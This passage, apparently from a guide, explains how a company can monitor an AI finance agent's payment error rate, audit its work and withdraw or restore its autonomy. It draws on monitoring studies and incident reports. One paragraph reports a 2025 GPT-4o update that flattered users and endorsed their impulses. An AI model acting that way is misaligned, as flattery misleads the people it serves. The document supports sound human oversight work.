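Four full-time reviewers work 160 hours a week, only six more than the cases require, so cases will have to wait when many arrive at once. If cases arrive at random during working hours, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 50 minutes with four reviewers and less than four minutes with five. Invoices often arrive together at the end of a month, so real waits would sometimes be much longer. A fifth reviewer would also cover holidays and leave time to look at difficult cases properly. The company could limit how many payments each person reviews in a day, as laboratories do with smear slides.

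### Choosing cases when hours run short

Suppose illness cuts the team to 120 hours in one week, 34 fewer than the plan needs. The company would do better to review 400 doubtful payments instead of 800 than to drop the random audits. Reviewing fewer doubtful payments frees 40 hours and lets through about one more mistake. The audits look easier to drop because nothing visibly goes wrong without them, but the company would then know nothing about the 3,200 payments it doesn't review.

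The order of the remaining cases also matters. Reviewing the most doubtful ones first seems natural, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste reviewers' time on errors they can't do anything about. Their ranking formula is

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r \times c \times h}{q}$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk that an answer is wrong, $c$ how easily a reviewer could correct it, $h$ the harm it would do, and $q$ the cost of review.

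The formula was tested on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk and ranking by review value both selected almost nothing but wrong answers. But about 102 of the wrong answers selected by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk. Ranking by review value instead of risk therefore reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

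The improvement had a drawback. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by harm, the share left unreviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8%, because the serious errors were often hard to correct. The formula left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. Park and colleagues chose the scores for harm and ease of correction themselves, and no human reviewers took part. The study shows that reviewing answers in order of risk alone can be a mistake, but it doesn't show how much a real team would gain from the formula.

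A payment is simpler, because the reviewer only has to stop a mistake, not correct it. The company can therefore replace $c$ with the catch rate and $h$ with the error cost in dollars. Suppose a clerk has 40 minutes left and four cases waiting:

| Case | Chance of error | Error cost | Catch rate | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague consulting invoice | 10% | $5,000 | 20% | 20 | $5.00 |
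| Amount differs from the purchase order | 4% | $2,000 | 95% | 4 | $19.00 |
| First invoice from a new supplier | 1.6% | $2,000 | 70% | 6 | $3.73 |
| Change of bank details | 1% | $60,000 | 70% | 30 | $14.00 |

If the clerk starts with the cases most likely to contain an error, the first three take 30 minutes and leave too little time for the change of bank details. Reviewing those three prevents an expected loss of about $198. If the clerk ranks the cases by the last column instead, the mismatched amount and the change of bank details come first. That leaves time for the new supplier's invoice but not the consulting invoice, and the three reviews prevent an expected loss of about $518.

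The consulting invoice still isn't safe to pay, because its low rank means only that this clerk is unlikely to recognise a mistake in it. The company should hold the payment and ask the manager who ordered the work, who may know at once whether it was done. The company also needs a maximum waiting time, or low-ranked cases could stay in the queue forever.

### When nobody answers

AWS's advice for unanswered requests is to pass them to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. The safe default differs between actions, so the company should decide on it before the agent starts work:

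| Waiting for review | Next step | If there is still no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change of bank details | a second reviewer after one day | keep the old details and hold payments to that supplier |
| Doubtful payment | a second reviewer two days before it is due | leave it unpaid and tell the supplier |
| Payment that releases an urgent shipment | a manager on call within an hour | follow a rule set in advance |
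| Small refund chosen for the daily check | another clerk the same afternoon | hold that day's refunds until the next morning |

The system should not approve bank details or doubtful payments just because no reviewer responded in time. A fraudster could send an invoice on a Friday evening, or send hundreds to fill the queue, and wait for the time limit to pass. Rejecting everything that times out can also cause harm, because an unpaid supplier may stop deliveries.

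If delaying an urgent shipment by a day might cost $500, releasing a payment with a 3% chance of error and an expected loss of $60 is cheaper than holding it until the next day. But the company should never release a payment on this basis if it was held because the account number isn't on file, since a fraudster can also mark an invoice urgent.

An approval can also go out of date. If a clerk approves a payment on Monday and the agent sends it on Thursday, the supplier may have cancelled the invoice by then, or another employee may have paid it. Each approval should therefore expire after a set time.

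## Noticing when error rates change and withdrawing autonomy

The finance agent's 0.2% error rate applies to one version of the agent and to the invoices the company received during the test. Either the agent or the invoices can change later, so the company needs an alarm that goes off when the error rate rises, and rules for how much autonomy the agent then loses.

### What changes an agent's error rate

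| Cause | Example | What the company might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | the new version misreads totals on some scans | a new version number, if the vendor announces it |
| Someone edits a prompt or tool | an instruction to be brief makes the agent skip a check | a change in the company's own files |
| The work changes | the company starts buying from foreign suppliers | more new suppliers and currencies |
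| Fraudsters adapt | a layout that fooled the agent once arrives from ten senders | perhaps nothing |
| Errors come to light late | a supplier reports in May that a March payment never arrived | a rise in May's count |

The last cause raises the measured error rate even though the agent has not changed. The company should therefore count each error in the week of the payment, not the week of the complaint.

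An agent's error rate can rise or fall when its work changes. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) took a model that predicted incomes in California with an error rate of 17.1% and applied it elsewhere. People in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from Californians by a similar amount, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An influx of new suppliers is therefore a reason to check more payments, but it doesn't prove that the agent's error rate has risen.

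### When a vendor's own tests missed the problem

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | a bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things |
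| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | coding quality fell |

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set. The deletion bug got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions idle for over an hour. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public's.

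A three-percentage-point drop in accuracy, which may sound tolerable for a coding agent, would raise the finance agent's error rate from 0.2% to 3.2%. Without review, wrong payments would then cost the company $256,000 a week.

InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found, without knowing the cause, that the agent had become more likely to start editing before doing any research. The finance company could look for a similar change in its own logs, for example by tracking how often the agent opens the purchase order before paying.

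An earlier case shows that error rates can rise even when the model version stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but a customer would still be wise to run its own tests.

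### Why the flagged cases give the wrong answer

Reviewers already see the 800 most doubtful payments each week, so it is tempting to use their findings as the alarm. Suppose an update makes the agent more confident in its mistakes:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 800 flagged payments | 7 | 3 |
| Errors in the other 3,200 | 1 | 32 |
| Error rate the reviewers see | 0.9% | 0.4% |
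| Error rate for all payments | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The reviewers would report that the agent had improved, even though wrong payments had more than quadrupled. The errors would have moved to payments the trigger doesn't select, but the reviewing plan's 160 random audits a week would still find some of them.

The simplest way to use the audits is to test each week's result separately. If 0.2% of payments are wrong, two or more errors among 160 audits should happen in only about 4% of weeks, so the company could treat two errors as an alarm. But because the test is repeated every week, the probability of at least one false alarm over a year would be 89%.

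Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary statistical test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, every time a new result arrived. Nothing in the data had changed, but 75% of the runs ended in a false alarm.

### A score that builds up

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead of starting afresh each week. An early use was in surgery, where Steiner and colleagues tracked whether a surgeon's patients had begun to die more often, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). The form for right-or-wrong results, which *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) sets out, is

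$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + W_n)$$

where $S_n$ is the score after $n$ audits and $W_n$ is the weight of the latest result. The weights depend on the rise the company wants to detect. Here it wants to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.2%. An error is five times as likely at 1%, so it adds the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61. A correct payment is slightly less likely at 1% (99% against 99.8%), so it subtracts 0.008. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4.

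| Audits | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 250 | all correct | 0 |
| 251 | wrong | 1.61 |
| 252 to 311 | all correct | 1.13 |
| 312 | wrong | 2.74 |
| 313 to 342 | all correct | 2.50 |
| 343 | wrong | 4.11, alarm |

About 200 correct payments cancel the effect of one error on the score. Three errors trigger the alarm if no more than about 100 correct payments separate the first from the third. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of correct payments doesn't hide a later rise in the error rate.

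The 0.2% baseline is conservative. Payments that no trigger selects for review should have an error rate closer to 0.03%, but the company still has to confirm that on new payments.

If the error rate rises to 1%, the alarm takes about 440 audits on average, or 2.8 weeks. If the rate stays at 0.2%, it sounds falsely about once in 17,500 audits, or once every two years. (The usual approximations give 490 and 10,000.) *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) calls these two averages the out-of-control and in-control run lengths. A company has to look at both, because it can improve either one at the expense of the other:

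| Alarm rule | Average time to notice a rise to 1% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more errors in a week | 2.1 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Three or more errors in a week | 4.6 weeks | 4.5 years |
| Score reaches 4 | 2.8 weeks | 2.1 years |

During those 2.8 weeks, the agent would make about 70 more wrong payments than at a 0.2% error rate, costing about $141,000. (Using the approximate figure of 490 audits gives 78 payments and $157,000.) The alarm would sound much sooner after a larger rise in errors. If every payment were wrong, it would sound at the third audit.

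Smaller rises take longer to detect. An increase to 0.4% would take about 2,700 audits, or 17 weeks. That delay is less harmful than it sounds because 0.4% is only just above the 0.3% break-even rate.

By the same calculation, if the company set the normal rate too low and the agent had been getting 0.4% wrong all along, the alarm would sound every 17 weeks even though nothing had changed. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) studies this problem. In one set of its simulations, a CUSUM set up with the wrong starting rate took between 13 and 487 observations on average to detect a change, depending on the size of the change.

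### What more audits buy

Auditing 320 payments a week instead of 160 would halve the average detection time to 1.4 weeks and save about $70,000 each time the error rate rose to 1%. The extra audits cost $960 a week, so they pay for themselves if such a rise happens at least once every 73 weeks. False alarms would double to about one a year.

The timing of the company's audits also affects how soon it can notice a fault. Cao proves that a monitor with a small checking budget faces two delays, the wait for its next check and the time needed to gather evidence. If accountants did all 160 audits on Friday, a fault that began on Monday would run for four days before anyone could see it. Auditing 32 payments a day requires the same number of audits and removes most of that wait.

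To shorten the remaining delay, Cao lets a shift in the inputs trigger extra checks, but the alarm still depends only on what the checks find. In his experiments, the delay barely changed as the budget shrank. However, after some harmless shifts the method selected almost every case for checking, so the company would need to cap the number of checks per week.

A fault in one kind of invoice can also be hard to see in the overall error rate. Suppose foreign invoices make up 5% of payments and their error rate jumps from 0.2% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to about 0.7%, and a random audit of 160 payments includes about eight foreign invoices. Li found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, but separate monitors for each topic did. The company could audit extra foreign invoices and score them separately, though each added score adds false alarms.

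### Bounds that hold at every look

A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas an anytime-valid method limits the chance of ever giving one, however often someone checks the data.

The test is easiest to understand as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is no higher than 0.2%. The company starts with an imaginary dollar. Each wrong payment multiplies the stake by 5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.992. If the error rate is exactly 0.2%, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, the company has strong evidence against the claim, even if somebody has been checking the stake after every payment.

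The stake uses the same weights as the CUSUM, since 1.61 is the natural logarithm of 5. But the CUSUM resets to zero after losses, which is like topping the stake back up to a dollar, so it keeps raising false alarms for as long as it runs.

Without the top-up, though, a year at 0.2% would shrink the stake to almost nothing. If the error rate then rose to 1%, the stake would typically take over seven months to reach $20. The company could start a new stake every quarter, but the 5% limit would apply to each quarter separately. The CUSUM is the better tool for detecting a sudden rise after a quiet year.

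*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an anytime-valid bound and a method meant to reduce the number of human checks. A second model judges many cases, people judge a few, and the people's answers are used to correct the model's bias. Suppose an AI checker reviews all 3,200 unreviewed payments and flags 2% as wrong. Among the 160 that accountants audit, the checker flags three (1.9%), but the accountants find only one error (0.6%). The checker therefore overestimates the error rate by about 1.25 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 0.75%.

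The estimate doesn't require an accurate checker, but a better checker makes it more precise. In a test with a question-answering model, the questions became harder at step 200 and the average error passed the allowed level at about step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using human answers alone. With the best of five checkers, it did so at step 450. The gain is modest. The default settings also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which many companies would find too high.

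Zhang and colleagues also track the average error since monitoring began. After a long period with few errors, this average reacts slowly to an increase. If the finance agent had a 0.2% error rate for 50 weeks and then 1%, its average would take about seven weeks to pass 0.3%, even if the company knew about every error. As with the stake, the company would need to restart the average from time to time.

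### When the checker changes instead of the agent

An AI checker can change too. If its developer releases a stricter version, the finance agent's scores fall even though its payments are as good as before. Going back to the agent's previous version would then waste effort.

Li's solution is a set of cases, called anchors, that people have already judged. The AI judge rescores them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of cases afterwards, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the judge. Otherwise it attributes the alarm to a change in the system.

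Li tested this with 200 anchors on two sets of language-model outputs, rescoring one anchor for every five ordinary cases. When Li replaced the judge with a different model version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one set and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the system. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the system appear to get worse. With a waiting window of 300 cases, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first set and all 120 on the second.

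The method needs enough anchors to react before the main monitor does. In another test, with only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 cases, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first set.

It is also designed to give the verdict "judge" when both the judge and the system have changed, which can hide a decline in the system. The company should therefore fix the judge and then measure the agent again. For the finance agent, the anchors could be 200 old payments whose right answers accountants have confirmed. New accountants could also assess some of them, since people differ too in what they count as an error.

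### Retesting after every update

Monitoring detects a bad update only after it has done some harm. A company can catch many bad updates earlier by treating any change to the model, prompt or tools as a new version that has to pass a test. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes automating this. Before each task, software compares a digital fingerprint of the running prompt with that of the approved prompt, and suspends the agent if they differ. A new version of the underlying model also suspends the agent until it passes the tests again, with no exceptions for the paper's two riskier classes of agent.

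Repeating the 18,600-payment acceptance test on new invoices would take nearly five weeks, which is too long to do for every update. The company can run the new version on the stored invoices from the first test, so accountants only need to review unclear differences in the results.

The company can also run the old and new versions side by side on a week's 4,000 new invoices. If they disagree on 40, an accountant can judge those in about four hours. The other invoices don't affect the comparison, because where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose only the new version was wrong on nine invoices and only the old one on five. The new version then made four more errors, or 0.1% of all the invoices. That difference could easily be chance, so the company should collect more disagreements before deciding.

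Good results on stored cases don't guarantee good results in use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) asks when a team may release an update based on such offline tests, without a trial on real users. The team needs a record of past updates showing that a better test score usually meant a better result in practice, even if the test agrees with human judgement on individual answers.

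Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, turns that record into a rule with three outcomes: release the update, drop it, or try it on some users first. In 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy, test scores predicted user behaviour so weakly that the rule called for a trial in every case. Measurement error can also make a useful test look poor. In Schultzberg's worked example, a test that explains 60% of the variation in real results appears to explain only 24%.

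Once a team releases updates without trials, it stops learning whether the test still predicts anything for those updates. Flagged payments pose the same problem, and Schultzberg's remedy is also a random audit. The team still runs trials on a random share of the updates that passed the test.

A trial helps only if it measures the right result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Offline tests had missed the problem, and users in the trial had liked the new version, although some testers had felt something was off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. A finance company could make the same mistake if it judged updates by how quickly suppliers were paid.

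### Two levels of response

Restoring full review at the first sign of trouble would be expensive, but waiting for certainty would let more errors through. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels of response. If the agent's reasoning departs moderately from its normal pattern, people examine a sample of its work. If the departure is more than 1.5 times the threshold, or if nobody has resolved a moderate one by a deadline, they take the agent out of service until it passes its tests again. Narayanan and Nagaraj have tried this only in a simulation with artificial data, which supports the two-level structure better than the number 1.5.

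The finance company could use its CUSUM score for both levels:

| Level | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | a score of 2, a sudden shift in the kinds of invoice, or an unusual number of complaints | accountants audit 300 more of the latest unreviewed payments |
| Hard | a score of 4, or an untested change to the model, prompt or tools | every payment waits for a person |

At an error rate of 0.2%, the score reaches 2 about once every 15 weeks. That is frequent, but the 300 extra audits it triggers cost only $1,800. At 1%, the score reaches 2 in about a week and a half. The audit results go into the same score. They add an average of 2.4 if the error rate is 1%, which is usually enough to reach the hard level, while at 0.2% the score tends to fall back towards zero. With outside help, the company could finish the audits in two days instead of waiting almost two weeks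 for the normal sample.

The hard level needs more staff than the company has. Reviewing the other 3,200 payments takes 320 hours a week, and the four reviewers have only six hours to spare. Without more help they would probably end up approving everything, so the company has to plan for the shortage in advance. It could go back to the last tested version of the agent, hold payments that aren't due yet, and borrow accountants to review the rest. If the 800 largest of the 3,200 payments account for 80% of the money, two extra people could review them and cover most of the possible loss.

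The company can also withdraw autonomy only for the tasks where it has evidence of a problem. If all the errors involve scanned invoices, the agent can keep paying digital ones. A fault in the underlying model may call for a broader response, because it could also affect tasks such as refunds.

Software should withdraw the agent's autonomy automatically by changing its permissions. A manager who had to decide each time could always find a reason to wait another week, particularly at the end of a quarter.

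### Giving autonomy back

After an alarm, the error rate will often fall even if nobody does anything, because three errors close together are partly bad luck. Two weeks with few errors after a repair are therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

How much evidence the company needs depends on whether it knows what went wrong:

| What the company found | Evidence before the agent pays alone again |
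|---|---|
| A known change caused the errors, and the company has undone it | the old results on the stored invoices, and no more than 2 errors in 630 new drafts |
| A new version or prompt fixes the fault | a pass on the stored invoices, and no more than 8 errors in 2,930 new drafts |
| No cause | no more than 43 errors in 18,600 new drafts |

As in the first tests, an accountant should judge the drafts without seeing the reviewers' decisions. The middle test rules out an error rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence, and an agent with a 0.2% error rate passes it about 86% of the time. At 800 payments a day, the test takes less than four days. The last row repeats the full acceptance test, because a fault nobody has found may return. The company can't tell a false alarm from a fault that comes and goes until it has collected more cases, so the full test applies even if the alarm was false.

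The CUSUM can also be made stricter for a while after autonomy returns. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) describes a headstart, which means starting the score above zero. If the finance company starts it at 2, two errors with fewer than about 150 correct payments among them will trigger the alarm. Detecting a return to a 1% error rate would then take about 310 audits instead of 440. If the agent is performing well, the headstart wears off after about 250 correct payments.

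### Late and very rare errors

All these detection times assume that an accountant can judge a payment on the day of the audit, but the company might have to wait 30 days to learn whether a supplier will dispute it. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would make about 110 extra wrong payments in that time, costing around $219,000. That is more than the company would lose while enough audit results accumulate to trigger the alarm. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* describes the same drawback in hospital monitoring that records only whether a patient came to harm within a fixed number of days. Charts that use the time of each event can detect a change sooner.

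The company can similarly count a dispute on the day it arrives, as long as it compares payments of the same age. Suppose suppliers report half of all wrong payments within ten days and the rest within 30. Last week's payments will then look better than last month's even if the error rate hasn't changed. Comparing the disputes from each batch's first ten days corrects for this and gives an answer 20 days earlier than waiting for every report, though with half as many errors to count. Calling a random sample of suppliers is faster still.

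For some actions, errors are too rare for any alarm to work. The agent handles 100 changes of bank details a week. If its error rate rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, errors would go from one every two years to one every ten weeks. Waiting for three errors would take about 30 weeks and cost $180,000.

Full review should therefore continue, but the company can still learn from events that happen more often than losses, such as drafts that reviewers reject or attempts to use a forbidden tool. It can also repeat its test attacks after every update. If a wrong account number gets past the reviewers, the company should investigate that case at once, since another may not occur for months.
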